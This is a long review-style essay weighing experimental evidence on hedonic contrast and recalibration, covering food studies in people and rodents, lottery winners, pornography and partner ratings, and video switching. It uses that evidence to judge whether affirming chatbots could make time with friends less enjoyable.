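Most people find the contrast idea intuitive, which is a problem for research on it. *The Time Course and Impact of Consumers' Erroneous Beliefs about Hedonic Contrast* (Novemsky and Ratner, 2003) reports four experiments in which people expected to enjoy something more when it followed something worse, even when they turned out to feel no such effect. In one task, people ate jellybeans in different orders and expected the order to affect their enjoyment of a neutral one more than it did.

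Morewedge, Gilbert and colleagues (2010), in *Consuming experience*, compared predictions with experience directly. They randomly assigned Harvard students either to eat potato chips or only to imagine eating them, and paired the chips with something better, such as chocolate, or something worse, such as sardines. Everyone marked their enjoyment of the chips on a line 143 millimetres long. The averages were:

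| When the other food came | Imagined, with better food | Imagined, with worse food | Eaten, with better food | Eaten, with worse food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chips | 74.6 | 115.4 | 96.9 | 94.4 |
| After the chips | 48.8 | 101.8 | 102.3 | 114.0 |
| Across the room, never tasted | 56.2 | 90.2 | 82.2 | 72.2 |

People who imagined eating the chips expected the other food to change their enjoyment by 34 to 53 millimetres. Among those who ate the chips, none of the three differences was statistically significant, and only one, a 12-millimetre difference among those who ate the chips first, was in the direction that contrast predicts. Each group had only about eight to eleven people, so the study could have missed a modest effect, but its results make effects as large as people imagined unlikely.

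Morewedge and colleagues attribute the gap to attention. Comparing two things takes mental effort because you have to hold both in mind. Someone eating a potato chip is busy tasting it, so they have less attention to spare for chocolate than someone imagining the chip. In a fourth experiment, the researchers made the comparison easier by replacing the chocolate and sardines with better and worse brands of chips. They predicted that this would affect people who were eating more than people who were imagining, and it did.

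Contrast is sometimes a real effect, not just a mistaken belief. In *Hedonic Contrast and Condensation* (Zellner, Allen and colleagues, 2006), people who had just drunk full-strength fruit juices rated diluted ones lower than people who hadn't. Two juices are easy to compare and clearly belong to one category, unlike potato chips and chocolate. That probably explains most of the disagreement between the two sets of experiments, though neither involved conversation.

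If attention works the same way in conversation, the woman is least likely to think of the chatbot when her friend is telling her something gripping. She would more easily compare the two during a lull, or on the way home as she thinks over the evening.

This is a reason to put less trust in studies of AI that ask people to predict their satisfaction. A study might ask people to read replies from a chatbot and a friend and say how satisfying each conversation would be, or to imagine seeing a friend after a month with an affirming chatbot. The answers would measure people's beliefs about contrast more than contrast itself. The same caution applies to some of the support for range-frequency theory. Smith and colleagues had students rate imaginary test scores and tips, and *Range-frequency models of within-subjects contextual effects* (Birnbaum and Rouvere, 2025) used hypothetical salaries.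 The equation may therefore describe predictions better than experience, in which case the fall from 0.50 to 0.31 is too large.

Memories are not much more reliable. Novemsky and Ratner found that shortly after the experience, people correctly remembered feeling no contrast, but after a long delay they recalled one. This error went away when people had concentrated on their enjoyment at the time. A user who tells an interviewer that friends have seemed disappointing since she got the app may be right, but she may also be remembering what she assumes happened. Ratings made during or just after a conversation are much better evidence.

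People can also predict too little change. *Affective forecasting* (Happier Lives Institute, 2025) lists projection bias, the tendency to exaggerate how much our future tastes will resemble our present ones, among forecasting errors. Someone who expects too much contrast on the first evening might therefore also fail to foresee a slow change in what she enjoys, so people's predictions tell us little about either the contrast or the slow change.

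### The lottery winners

The best-known evidence that a great reward can permanently spoil small ones comes from a study of lottery winners. Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman (1978), in *Lottery winners and accident victims*, interviewed 22 people who had won large prizes in the Illinois state lottery and 22 people from the same areas who hadn't. Drawing on Helson's theory, they reasoned that winning would make ordinary pleasures seem duller by comparison, while the thrill of the money itself wore off.

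On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 and the others at 3.82, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the winners rated everyday pleasures lower, at an average of 3.33 compared with 3.82 for the others. These pleasures included talking with a friend and getting a compliment, as well as eating breakfast and watching television, so the comparison is unusually close to the claim about chatbots.

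This small study is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. Brickman and colleagues didn't measure the winners' enjoyment before they won, so the groups may already have differed. They also asked people to rate breakfast in an interview rather than while eating it. As we saw, people asked this way report contrast they don't feel. A winner who treats the jackpot as the top of the scale may also rate breakfast lower without liking it any less.

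Later studies with larger samples and better comparisons found that winning the lottery does improve wellbeing. *Money and mental wellbeing* (Gardner and Oswald, 2007) found that British people who had won between £1,000 and £120,000 had improved by 1.4 points on a 36-point mental wellbeing questionnaire two years after the win. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after the draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than comparable players who had won less, and the difference showed no sign of fading. The effects on day-to-day happiness and mental health were smaller.

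These studies count against the popular belief that lottery winners end up no happier than anyone else. They don't directly test whether winners enjoy everyday pleasures less, because they measured wellbeing and satisfaction with life as a whole, not enjoyment of breakfast or a chat with a friend. A winner could be more satisfied with life and still enjoy breakfast less, but the evidence that winners do enjoy such things less still comes mainly from those 44 interviews.

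### Brief contrast and lasting recalibration

A rat that recovers within a week has shown contrast, not recalibration. Under Parducci's equation, whether the woman has recalibrated depends on whether the chatbot conversations stay in her comparison set after she stops having them.

But someone who uses a chatbot every day never gives the effect time to wear off. Flaherty and colleagues tested something similar by giving one group of rats 32% sucrose and 4% sucrose on alternate days. On each 4% day, these rats drank less than the comparison group, and the effect was as strong after nine drops in concentration as at the beginning. In another group, whose solution changed every two days, the effect had largely gone by the second day of 4%.

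The rats' reaction was short-lived, but it came back each time the reward dropped. This may depend on the set-up, since Flaherty and colleagues mention an earlier study with food pellets in an alley in which the effect didn't recur on the second drop. If people respond like the rats drinking sucrose, a woman who talks to a chatbot each night could find her friends a little flat every day for a year without any lasting change in her standard. A questionnaire at the end of that year couldn't distinguish this from recalibration, but taking the chatbot away for a couple of weeks and measuring again could. If her enjoyment of her friends returns, the cause was contrast, and the remedy is a break.

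Brief contrast is well supported, though the effect is usually weaker than people expect. Studies have repeatedly found it in rats, and in people tasting drinks or looking at faces and flowers, provided that they put the better and the worse thing in the same category. There is much less evidence for recalibration, mostly one small study of lottery winners and some rats that kept avoiding saccharin after they had apparently stopped disliking it. Research on reward therefore makes it plausible that an affirming chatbot could make a conversation with a friend later the same day somewhat less enjoyable, but gives little reason to expect the effect to last after someone stops using the chatbot.

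## Has engineered food changed what people enjoy?

Barrett and Mishra both class processed food as a supernormal stimulus. Researchers can test whether it makes plainer food less appealing by feeding animals or people rich food for weeks, then offering them plain food.

### Mice that turn down their usual food

The strongest evidence that this happens comes from mice. In *High fat food biases hypothalamic and mesolimbic expression of consummatory drives* (2020), Mazzone, Liang-Guallpa and colleagues gave one group only chow, the balanced pellets that laboratory mice normally eat. A second group had both chow and a diet with 60% of its calories from fat. After eight weeks, the team took the fatty food away for two weeks. At several points they left mice without food overnight and then measured how much chow each one ate in an hour.

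Mice that had only ever had chow ate about the same amount of it after each fast. Those with access to fatty food ate far less chow after equally long fasts. When the team offered them both foods after a fast, they ate plenty of the fatty one, so they hadn't lost their appetite. In a separate test, a single day of access to fatty food reduced how much chow the mice ate. When the team took the fatty food away after eight weeks, the mice ate so little chow that they quickly lost weight.

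Mice on a fatty diet also gain weight, and a fat mouse might need less food after a night without any. To check this, the team limited how much fatty food some mice ate, keeping them as light as the mice on chow. These mice also ate less chow after a fast, but their intake was back to its original level two weeks after the fatty food ended. Mice that had eaten freely still ate less chow than before at that point, though the gap had narrowed, so the lasting part of the effect may depend partly on weight gain. But among the mice that ate freely, those that gained the most weight weren't the ones that lost the most interest in chow.

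The team also recorded from neurons that become active when a mouse is short of food and normally fall quiet when food appears. After the fatty diet, chow quieted these neurons less, even before the mouse took a bite. Within a week, the mice also released less dopamine when they fetched a chow pellet, and only about as much for a fatty pellet as they had for chow at the start. The response to chow had fallen below the response to fatty food, much as the range-frequency calculation put the woman's friends below the chatbot.

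Comparison can't explain everything that happened to the mice. Liquid food quieted the hunger neurons less after a fatty diet even when Mazzone and colleagues put it directly into the stomach, where the mice couldn't taste it. The US National Institute of Diabetes and Digestive and Kidney Diseases describes a related experiment that let mice deliver fat to their own stomachs. Mice on a long high-fat diet did this less than mice on a low-fat one, but they did it more when given OEA, a chemical messenger that the gut makes less of on a high-fat diet. These mice had become less sensitive to fat in the gut, which has no obvious equivalent in conversation.

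### A weaker response to all rewards

Rats on a rich diet can also become less responsive to rewards other than food. In *Dopamine D2 receptors in addiction-like reward dysfunction and compulsive eating*, Johnson and Kenny (2010) implanted electrodes that let rats earn pulses of rewarding brain stimulation, and measured the weakest current each rat would work for. For 40 days, 11 rats then had almost constant access to rich human food, 11 had it for an hour a day, and nine had only chow. As the rats with almost constant access got fatter, they needed an increasingly strong current. They still needed a stronger current two weeks after the rich food ended.

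Comparison between foods doesn't easily explain this result, because the reward was an electric pulse. The rats seem to have become less responsive to rewards in general. If the same thing happened to people, they would enjoy music and sunshine less as well as plain food. That is a much broader effect than the one suggested for chatbots, which is that they could make human company less satisfying.

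The rats with access for only an hour a day ate about two-thirds of their daily calories in that hour, yet their response to the current didn't weaken. A daily binge on food they clearly preferred to chow wasn't enough to dull their response to reward, at least over 40 days.

*Shift of Circadian Feeding Pattern by High-Fat Diets* (Morales, Del Olmo and colleagues, 2012) gives another reason to doubt that comparison is the main cause. The researchers measured how strongly mice preferred a compartment where they had previously found food. Mice that had eaten freely from a fatty diet for eight weeks showed a weaker preference than mice on a control diet. This was true when the compartment had held plain food, as comparison would predict, but also when it had held chocolate cereal.

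Some mice ate as many calories of the fatty diet as the mice that ate freely, but at normal mealtimes for the last four weeks. After two months on that diet, they still found plain food as rewarding as the control mice did. They were also much leaner than the group that ate freely, so either the extra weight or the constant snacking may have made plain food less rewarding for that group.

The loss of interest in plain food can be short-lived. In *Junk food diet-induced obesity increases D2 receptor autoinhibition*, rats that came off a diet of rich human food ate less chow and took less sugar, but only temporarily.

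Together, these studies make it very likely that rich food can put rodents off plain food. They are weaker evidence that the animals enjoy plain food less, because the studies measured what the animals ate, worked for or approached, which is closer to wanting than to liking.

### Eight weeks of yoghurt

NIDDK's *Your brain on high-fat food*, which describes experiments by Mazzone and colleagues, notes that researchers still need to confirm the findings in humans. Edwin Thanarajah, DiFeliceantonio and colleagues came closest to doing so in *Habitual daily intake of a sweet and fatty snack modulates reward processing* (2023). They randomly assigned 49 normal-weight adults, mostly in their twenties, to eat one of two yoghurts twice a day for eight weeks, on top of their usual diet. One yoghurt was high in fat and sugar. The other was low in both but had more protein and the same number of calories.

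Before and after the eight weeks, everyone tasted puddings at four levels of fat, from 0% to 15.6%. They rated how fatty each pudding tasted, how much they wanted it and how much they liked it.

The clearest change was that people who had eaten the rich yoghurt wanted the fat-free pudding less than the other group did. The yoghurt had no detectable effect on how fatty they rated the puddings, so this wasn't because the puddings tasted different to them. The two groups also didn't differ in how much weight they gained, so the rich yoghurt seems to have changed people's preferences without first making them fatter.

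But people who ate the rich yoghurt also wanted the fattiest pudding less, which is hard to explain if the yoghurt simply raised their standards. If they had come to prefer more fat, they should have wanted that pudding as much as before, or more. If they had started to judge all puddings more harshly, they should also have wanted the middle two less, but there was no significant drop for either. Perhaps people came to prefer puddings that resembled the yoghurt they were used to, but the trial wasn't designed to test that.

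Some of the reported statistics are also inconsistent. The team first tested whether the yoghurts' effect on wanting depended on the level of fat. They report a test statistic of F = 2.56 and a p-value of 0.039, below the usual cut-off of 0.05. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect.) But with the degrees of freedom they give, 3 and 135, that F corresponds to a p-value of about 0.058, which is above the cut-off. At least one of the printed numbers is therefore probably wrong. The result for the fat-free pudding alone was much stronger, with p = 0.0004.

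Liking matters more to the devaluation claim, but the same overall test found no significant effect on it (p = 0.31). The team had predicted from the animal work that liking for the leanest pudding would fall, so they tested that pudding separately and found that it had (p = 0.015, with a Cohen's d of roughly 0.7 when estimated from the reported statistics). Because the team predicted this result, it deserves more weight than a pattern noticed afterwards. Still, it comes from one pudding out of four in a fairly small trial, and the overall test gives no good reason to think that this pudding behaved differently from the others.

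Edwin Thanarajah and colleagues speculate that the change occurred because the gut had become less sensitive to fat, as in the mice, and don't attribute it to comparison. They tested people only at the end of the eight weeks, so nobody knows how long the change lasted.

Participants also tasted apple juices with different amounts of added sugar. By the end, both the group given rich yoghurt and the group given low-sugar yoghurt wanted the less sweet juices less than they had at the start. Without the low-sugar group, researchers would probably have attributed this change to the rich yoghurt.

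Edwin Thanarajah and colleagues also cite a four-year study of adolescents in which those who ate more fat liked a rich milkshake more and a low-fat one less. Devaluation would produce this pattern, but the teenagers who ate more fat may have already disliked low-fat food.

### Six months of sweet food

The best evidence against a rising standard comes from a larger and longer experiment, *The Sweet Tooth Trial* (Cad, Mars and colleagues, 2025), which supplied 180 Dutch adults with about half of their daily food for six months. Sweet foods made up 7% of the items supplied to one group, 35% in another and 80% in the third. The trial tested the theory that eating sweet-tasting foods strengthens the taste for them, which is the basis for many health agencies' advice to eat fewer of them.

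At each visit, participants tasted lemonades, custards and cakes, half in familiar flavours such as strawberry and half in unfamiliar ones such as elderflower. Each came in five levels of sweetness, and participants rated how much they liked every sample from 0 to 100. To keep expectations from influencing the ratings, the researchers told participants that the study was about the colour, taste and texture of food. Only 9% guessed its real purpose.

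The three groups didn't differ in how much their liking for sweetness changed, how much their perception of its strength changed, or how much the share of sweet foods they chose from a breakfast buffet changed. After the trial, participants drifted back to their old eating habits on their own.

The diets differed less than the headline percentages suggest, because participants chose the rest of their food themselves. Sweet foods provided about 14%, 21% and 27% of calories in the three groups, though the plan was for at least 40% in the sweetest diet. The trial is good evidence that a moderate change in how often people eat sweet things makes little difference to how much they like sweetness, but weaker evidence about an extreme change.

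The trial also tested only how often people ate sweet things. All of the food came from ordinary supermarkets, so people in the sweetest group ate more fruit biscuits and chocolate spread than before, but probably nothing sweeter than they were used to. A supernormal stimulus is supposed to go beyond the familiar range. In Parducci's equation, eating sweet foods more often would lower the rank of a mildly sweet one, but only a food sweeter than any before would stretch the range. The trial is evidence against the frequency effect for sweetness, but it provides little evidence about the range effect.

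The nutrition scholar Marion Nestle objected to the trial's funding in *Industry-funded study of the week* (2026). The money came partly from the American Beverage Association, the International Sweeteners Association, Cargill and Unilever, all of which would benefit if people worried less about sweet food. Several of the researchers had also received money from food or sweetener companies. According to the trial's disclosure, the companies could give only non-binding advice, and an independent committee oversaw the work. The researchers also registered their analysis plan and analysed the data before they knew which group was which.

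These safeguards make it harder to skew the result, though funders can still influence which questions researchers ask. Nestle mainly objects to the conclusion about health advice, because sugar is bad for people even if it doesn't change their tastes. That could be true without weakening the finding about liking.

Earlier research supports this. According to *Sweetness preference and its impact on energy intake and body weight*, people who cut down on sweet foods for three to six months didn't come to prefer less sweetness. Over periods shorter than a month, eating a lot of sweet food reduced the preference for it. After a day of mostly sweet food, for instance, people tended to want savoury snacks. This looks more like habituation than a growing appetite for sweetness.

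### Less salt and less sugar

In a study published in 1982 by Bertino, Beauchamp and Engelman, young adults ate a low-sodium diet for five months. They came to prefer less salt in soup and crackers, and the crackers tasted saltier to them. The preferences of a comparison group on their usual diet didn't shift in this way. Cad and colleagues accept that the preference for salt follows the amount in people's diets, and contrast it with sweetness, for which reviews haven't found the same pattern.

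These people had come to enjoy food they would once have found bland. The study was small, but it is the closest that human food research comes to showing recalibration, because the change developed over months of ordinary eating rather than after a single salty or unsalted meal.

Wise and colleagues tried something similar with sugar in 2016. For three months, one group replaced 40% of the calories they got from simple sugars with other foods. By the third month, this group rated vanilla puddings as about 40% sweeter than a control group did, but no more or less pleasant.

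The perceived strength of a flavour and the pleasure it gives can change separately, so people who come to find ordinary pudding very sweet may enjoy it as much as before. Both changed when people ate less salt, but only the perceived strength changed when they ate less sugar. After eating the rich yoghurt, people wanted the lean pudding less, although it tasted no less fatty to them. Part of the change in sweetness ratings may even come from people using the word "sweet" differently.

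The same distinction applies to conversation. After months of talking to an affirming chatbot, a woman might become more sensitive to disagreement and find a friend's mild question blunt. She might still enjoy seeing the friend as much as before.

### Eating more without enjoying it more

People eat more when their food is ultra-processed, meaning made industrially and largely from ingredients that home cooks don't use. In 2019, Hall and colleagues had 20 adults live in a research hospital for a month, eating ultra-processed food for two weeks and minimally processed food for the other two, in random order. The researchers matched the meals they served for calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt, and let people eat as much as they liked.

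People ate about 500 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet and gained nearly a kilo. On the other diet, they lost about as much weight. Yet they didn't rate the ultra-processed meals as significantly more pleasant.

This is some evidence against the idea that people overeat processed food because it is irresistibly delicious. People also ate the ultra-processed meals faster, and softer food with more calories per bite can lead someone to overeat without enjoying it more. If so, the food needn't have raised anyone's standard for how good a meal should taste, because people didn't think it tasted better.

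The trial doesn't rule out that some processed foods are unusually delicious. The researchers compared two complete menus, each of which had to be pleasant enough to live on for two weeks, and a favourite brand of ice cream might well taste better than anything on either one.

### The dispute over dopamine

A popular explanation for overeating is that foods high in fat and sugar cause a surge of dopamine similar to the one caused by addictive drugs. Darcey and colleagues (2025), in *Brain dopamine responses to ultra-processed milkshakes are highly variable*, looked for this surge in 50 healthy young adults, some lean and some obese. They used a radioactive tracer that attaches to the same receptors as dopamine. When the brain releases a lot of dopamine, the dopamine pushes some of the tracer off, and a PET scanner picks up a weaker signal. Researchers have used this method to detect the effects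 of addictive drugs.

Half an hour after people drank a milkshake high in fat and sugar, their brain dopamine had not changed significantly on average (p = 0.62). Responses varied widely between people but were not significantly related to body fat. Darcey and colleagues concluded that any dopamine response was probably much smaller than the response to many addictive drugs, and too small for standard PET methods to detect.

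In *Missed signals*, a one-page letter to the same journal, Avena, Gold and Gearhardt (2025) replied that PET imaging may fail to capture how addictive ultra-processed food can be. Darcey and colleagues partly agree, saying that a response could have been too small to see. The measurements also began 30 minutes after the drink, so they could have missed a brief response at the first sip. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the strong version of the theory, in which a milkshake acts on the brain much as a drug does.

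In any case, a surge of dopamine would mainly reflect wanting. In Mazzone's mice, fatty pellets also raised dopamine no more than chow had at the beginning, and the important change was that the response to chow weakened. A scan of someone drinking a milkshake can't show a change like that. Researchers would have to scan people eating plain food before and after several weeks of rich food.

Edwin Thanarajah and colleagues used functional MRI, which tracks blood flow rather than dopamine, to scan people before and after eight weeks of eating rich yoghurt. Afterwards, several brain regions responded more strongly to a milkshake and to the signal that one was coming. But the scans compared the milkshake with a tasteless liquid, so they don't show how the brain responded to ordinary food.

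### Which tastes shift

The human experiments differ in which taste they tested and in what changed:

| Taste | Change in diet | Perceived strength | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt | Less salt for five months | Crackers tasted saltier | People preferred less salt |
| Sweetness | Less sugar for three months | Puddings tasted sweeter | No change in pleasantness |
| Sweetness | More or fewer sweet foods for six months | No change | No change in liking |
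| Fat | Rich yoghurt for eight weeks | No change | Less wanting for the leanest and fattiest puddings, and possibly less liking for the leanest |

The evidence that fat changes what people enjoy comes from 49 people of normal weight, who could take part only if they wanted the yoghurt and milkshake at least moderately. The salt result comes from an even smaller group, though it fits other research on salt. The evidence that sweetness preferences don't change is better because the main trial had 180 people, but none of them ate anything unusually sweet.

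Whether a richer diet makes people enjoy plain food less depends on the taste. This may be because babies like sweetness from birth, while the amount of salt people prefer seems to depend more on what they are used to. If the enjoyment of company works like the taste for salt, months of constant affirmation could raise the amount of agreement a person needs from friends, and months without it could lower that amount again. If it works like the taste for sweetness, the amount would hardly change.

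## Has idealised media changed how people see their partners and their daily lives?

Barrett also counts pornography as a supernormal stimulus. Critics say that a man who often looks at unusually beautiful women may find his wife less attractive, although she hasn't changed. This resembles the harm suggested for chatbots. Psychologists began testing the idea in the 1970s, using a television show.

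In a study published in 1980, the psychologist Douglas Kenrick and his colleague Sara Gutierres asked 81 male students to rate a photograph of an average-looking woman. Those who were watching *Charlie's Angels*, a series about three glamorous detectives, rated her as less attractive than the others did. In Slate's *The Replication Crisis Meets Pornography* (2016), Kenrick compares the effect to taking a hand out of cold water, after which the next thing it touches feels warmer than it is.

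The men chose whether to watch, so viewers may have differed from non-viewers in other ways. But Cogan and colleagues later found contrast effects between faces in controlled experiments, so the result is believable. However, it concerns a stranger whom the students could judge only by her looks.

### Centrefolds and partners

In 1989, Kenrick, Gutierres and Goldberg tested whether the effect extended to people's own partners. They told heterosexual men and women that the study was about judgements of controversial art. *3 Studies Refute Idea that Exposure to Sexy Centerfolds Harms Men's Relationships* (Lehmiller, 2016) describes how each person was randomly assigned to look at either 16 nude centrefolds of the opposite sex or 16 abstract artworks. Everyone then answered questions about how attracted they were to their partner and how much they loved them. Men who had seen the centrefolds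 reported less attraction and love than men who had seen the art, but the pictures made no difference to the women's answers.

Kenrick's explanation, as he told Slate, was partly that the pictures changed his sense of "the universe of possibilities". A man who believes he has better alternatives may feel less committed. This differs slightly from contrast, because he could find his wife as attractive as ever and still start to wonder about other women.

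The bigger problem is the sample. Lehmiller notes that the study included only 30 men. If 15 saw each set of pictures, the two groups had to differ by a Cohen's d of about 0.75 before the result could reach statistical significance:

d = t × √(2/n) = 2.05 × √(2/15) ≈ 0.75

Here t is the usual threshold for a sample of this size, and n is the number of men in each group. If the true effect were 0.2, an experiment like this would detect it less than one time in ten. When it did, the estimated effect would be more than three times its true size.

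### Three repetitions

Nobody published a repeat of the experiment for more than 25 years. Then Rhonda Balzarini, Kiersten Dobson, Kristi Chin and Lorne Campbell, at the University of Western Ontario, ran it three times. They expected to find the effect and hoped to build on it, for example by measuring men's physical responses to their partners. Kenrick advised them to use recent centrefolds and later reviewed their paper, which came out in 2017.

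Each repetition had at least 120 men and 90 women, and none found that centrefolds reduced men's attraction to or love for their partners. The team also found no support for the effect when they pooled the new results with the original one, Balzarini told Dolan (2017) in *Study: Exposure to pornography doesn't reduce attraction and love for romantic partners*. Luntz (2017), in *Perhaps Porn Doesn't Make Men Fall Out of Love After All*, puts the combined sample at ten times the original. With at least 360 men, the three experiments together would almost certainly have detected a medium-sized effect (d = 0.5), though they could easily have missed one of 0.1.

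The simplest explanation is that the 1989 result was a fluke or a large overestimate. If so, there was never good evidence that pictures of strangers change how men feel about their partners.

Kenrick gave Slate other possible reasons for the different results. The original participants came to a laboratory, while the new ones took part online, where they may have paid less attention. Some may have been sitting in cafés, too embarrassed to react normally. Balzarini and Lehmiller replied that if the effect depends on a laboratory setting, it may not matter much in real relationships. Lehmiller added that people now see most pornography online anyway.

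### Has the damage already been done?

One explanation Kenrick suggested was that "maybe the damage has been done." In the 1980s, people looked at erotic magazines only occasionally. By 2016, the website Pornhub claimed 100 million visitors a day. If years of such images had already changed men's standards, seeing 16 more images would make little difference.

This would be recalibration across a whole population. The repetitions couldn't have detected it, because the men who looked at abstract art would have recalibrated too, and the two groups would have given the same answers.

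Range-frequency theory shows how this could happen. Suppose a man compares his partner's looks with those of 100 other women and finds her more attractive than 50 of them. Her frequency value, the share of the others that she outranks, is 0.50. If he then sees 16 centrefolds in an experiment and finds them all more attractive than her, her value falls to 50/116, or 0.43. But if he had already seen 5,000 such pictures, her value would be about 0.01 both before and after the experiment.

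Taken literally, this implies that most men who watch pornography now rank their partners near the bottom, which seems unlikely. In Lawless and Karantzas (2024), *Porn or Partner Arousal?*, 83% of the 309 participants had used pornography in the past month. On similar seven-point scales, they averaged 4.9 for sexual arousal by their partner and 3.9 for arousal by pornography. They rated the quality of their relationships at 6 out of 7. The participants were recruited on Reddit, and the study had no comparison group that had never seen pornography, so we can't know whether the scores would once have been higher. Still, they don't suggest that partners can no longer compete. Perhaps most people don't put their partner and a performer in the same category.

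A better test would be to have people give up pornography. In-Mind's *A primer on porn and relationships* describes a small experiment in which people gave up either pornography or their favourite food for three weeks. Those who gave up pornography reported more commitment to their partners. This fits Kenrick's suggestion, but the participants knew what they were giving up and could guess why. They may also have felt more committed because they had more sex with their partners or felt less guilty.

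Zillmann and Bryant ran the opposite test in an experiment published in 1988, adding weekly sessions of pornography for six weeks. Participants became less satisfied with their partners' appearance, sexual curiosity and sexual performance. This is the older experiment most worth repeating, because repeated exposure is a much closer test of recalibration than 16 pictures in one sitting.

### The pirate films

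A newer experiment did find that pornography lowered men's ratings of their partners. In *Shiver Me Timbers!*, McLean (2025) randomly assigned 144 people in relationships to watch half an hour of a pornographic pirate film, the action film *Pirates of the Caribbean*, or a children's pirate animation. McLean included the action film to separate the effect of sexual content from that of general excitement, which a comparison with abstract art can't do. Participants then answered questions about their partners, relationships and sexual attitudes.

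In an experiment described in *Heterosexual men rate partners less favorably after pornography exposure* (Dolan, 2025), heterosexual men who watched a pornographic film rated their partners less favourably than those who watched either of two other films. The experiment didn't find this effect in women or in people of other sexual orientations.

| Experiment | Men | What they saw | Effect on men's view of their partner |
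|---|---|---|---|
| Kenrick and colleagues, 1989 | 30 | 16 centrefolds or 16 abstract artworks, in a laboratory | Less attraction and love |
| Balzarini and colleagues, 2017 | At least 120 in each of three experiments | 16 centrefolds or 16 abstract artworks, online | None found |
| McLean, 2025 | At most about 48 | 30 minutes of a pornographic, action or animated film | Lower ratings among heterosexual men |

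If Kenrick is right that men had become too saturated to react by 2017, it is odd that they reacted a few years later. Both results could be correct if still pictures have become too tame to have an effect but films have not. Balzarini raised the possibility that a nude centrefold may no longer be enough.

But the new result has the same weakness as the 1989 one. About two-thirds of the participants were women, which leaves at most about 48 men across three films, or 16 per film, and not all of them were heterosexual.

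McLean also measured many outcomes, which makes it more likely that some differences arose by chance. Some of the other differences are hard to explain. For example, people who watched the action film were less uncertain about their partners than those who watched the animation, and contrast can't account for this because neither film had sexual content.

The focus on heterosexual men may also have developed partly in response to the data. A conference poster, Limke-McLean (2023), *Do Straight Men Ruin Everything?*, seems to describe an earlier stage of the same project. In the full sample, people who watched pornography differed from the action group on seven outcomes, but not from the animation group. The results changed when the analysis included only heterosexual men. Kenrick's work was a good reason to look at this group, but a result that depends on a small subgroup needs to be replicated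 in a larger sample before anyone relies on it.

### What happens in real relationships

Surveys can cover years of use, unlike experiments, which last about an hour. In *Pornography, Preference for Porn-Like Sex, Masturbation, and Men's Sexual and Relationship Satisfaction*, Miller, McBain and colleagues (2019) cite an analysis that pooled many earlier studies. Men who used more pornography were slightly less satisfied with their relationships. The average correlation was −0.12, which means that pornography use statistically accounts for about 1.4% of the variation in men's satisfaction. For women, the correlation was −0.03, which is practically zero.

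Even that much may not be an effect of pornography, because unhappy men may watch more of it. Miller and colleagues describe a study of newlyweds in which husbands' use and their satisfaction each predicted the other. The sociologist Sam Perry tried to separate cause from effect using a survey of more than 1,000 Americans, who were interviewed in 2006 and again in 2012. Those who had used more pornography in 2006 tended to report worse marriages in 2012, even compared with people whose marriages had been equally good at the start. Lawless and Karantzas similarly found that people who were more aroused by pornography had larger declines in relationship quality, stability and sexual satisfaction over the next two months.

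These studies make it less likely that bad relationships explain the whole pattern, but they don't show that people's standards rose. Moral disapproval could also produce it. A man who thinks pornography is wrong may feel ashamed of using it, and his wife may find out and feel betrayed. Either could damage the marriage without making her less attractive to him. Lawless and Karantzas didn't account for how religious their participants were, so they couldn't test this explanation.

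Couples who watch pornography together tend to report better relationships, according to PsyPost's *Romantic partners who watch together report higher relationship quality*, which describes data on 761 heterosexual couples. If the main problem were that partners look worse in comparison with performers, watching together shouldn't help, because the performers are just as attractive. But couples who are happy to watch together may have got on better to begin with.

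The difference between men and women also appears in their partners' sexual satisfaction. *Porn use and men's and women's sexual performance* followed a large sample over three rounds of surveys. Men's partners became less sexually satisfied as the men's use increased, while changes in women's use had no detectable effect on their partners. A man's higher standards don't directly explain why his partner enjoys sex less, though they might make him a worse lover.

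Miller and colleagues tested the idea of raised standards more directly, in two surveys of about 330 heterosexual men each. If pornography leads men to want things their partners don't provide, that preference should account for their dissatisfaction. Men who used more pornography did have a stronger preference for the kind of sex it shows, but this didn't explain why they were less satisfied. The preference may even have improved their sex lives by adding variety. The data fitted a different explanation, in which men who use pornography masturbate more and so have less appetite for sex with their partners. This explanation doesn't require any change in their standards. Each survey questioned the men only once, so it can't establish that either process caused the dissatisfaction.

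### Skipping through videos

Video apps also offer an endless supply of new things to watch. *Fast-Forward to Boredom* (Tam and Inzlicht, 2024) reports seven experiments with 1,223 people that tested whether skipping through videos and articles makes people more bored.

First, 231 students imagined spending ten minutes either with a video they couldn't skip or with the freedom to skip. They expected to be less bored if they could skip, and 81% preferred that option. But when 159 other students tried both, they were slightly more bored when they could jump between videos (3.72 on a seven-point scale) than when they had to watch a single one (3.26; d = 0.25). They also enjoyed it less. Skipping within one video had a similar effect. When students chose their own videos on YouTube, the difference in boredom shrank to 0.16 and there was no clear difference in satisfaction.

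Two further experiments, one using articles and the other videos, recruited American adults from a wider range of ages. Overall, switching made no difference to boredom in either. So switching can make the media itself a little duller, at least for students, but this isn't a general rule.

The devaluation claim is about what comes next. Every participant tried both conditions, in random order, so Tam and Inzlicht could check whether a single video seemed duller to people who had just been switching. In the three student experiments, they found no such effect. In the one with articles, the average boredom scores were:

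| Group | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| Single article first | 2.13 (single article) | 2.54 (switching) |
| Switching first | 2.63 (switching) | 3.07 (single article) |

The single article scored 3.07 among people who had already been switching and 2.13 among those who read it first. PsyPost's *New psychology research shows digital switching to avoid boredom often backfires* reports the interpretation that switching had raised how much engagement people wanted. Tam and Inzlicht also consider contrast possible, but point out that people's moods tend to sink during a study.

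The table fits moods sinking over time at least as well. Both groups became about 0.4 points more bored between the first task and the second, though one moved to a single article and the other moved away from one. The group that switched first was also about half a point more bored from the start. That gap could be an effect of switching or a chance difference between the groups, but it can't be a contrast with a task they hadn't done yet.

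None of these experiments measured whether a walk or a family dinner seemed duller afterwards. Tam and Inzlicht cite other research in which using a smartphone during social occasions made people enjoy them less. This is close to the worry about human company, but the phone was competing for attention at the time, so putting it away might solve the problem. They also cite surveys in which young people's boredom rose between 2008 and 2020. In a later article, described in Kara-Yakoubian (2024), *Research suggests people are getting more bored*, they suggest that digital media may have contributed. Much else changed in those years, so the trend alone isn't enough to show that digital media played a part.

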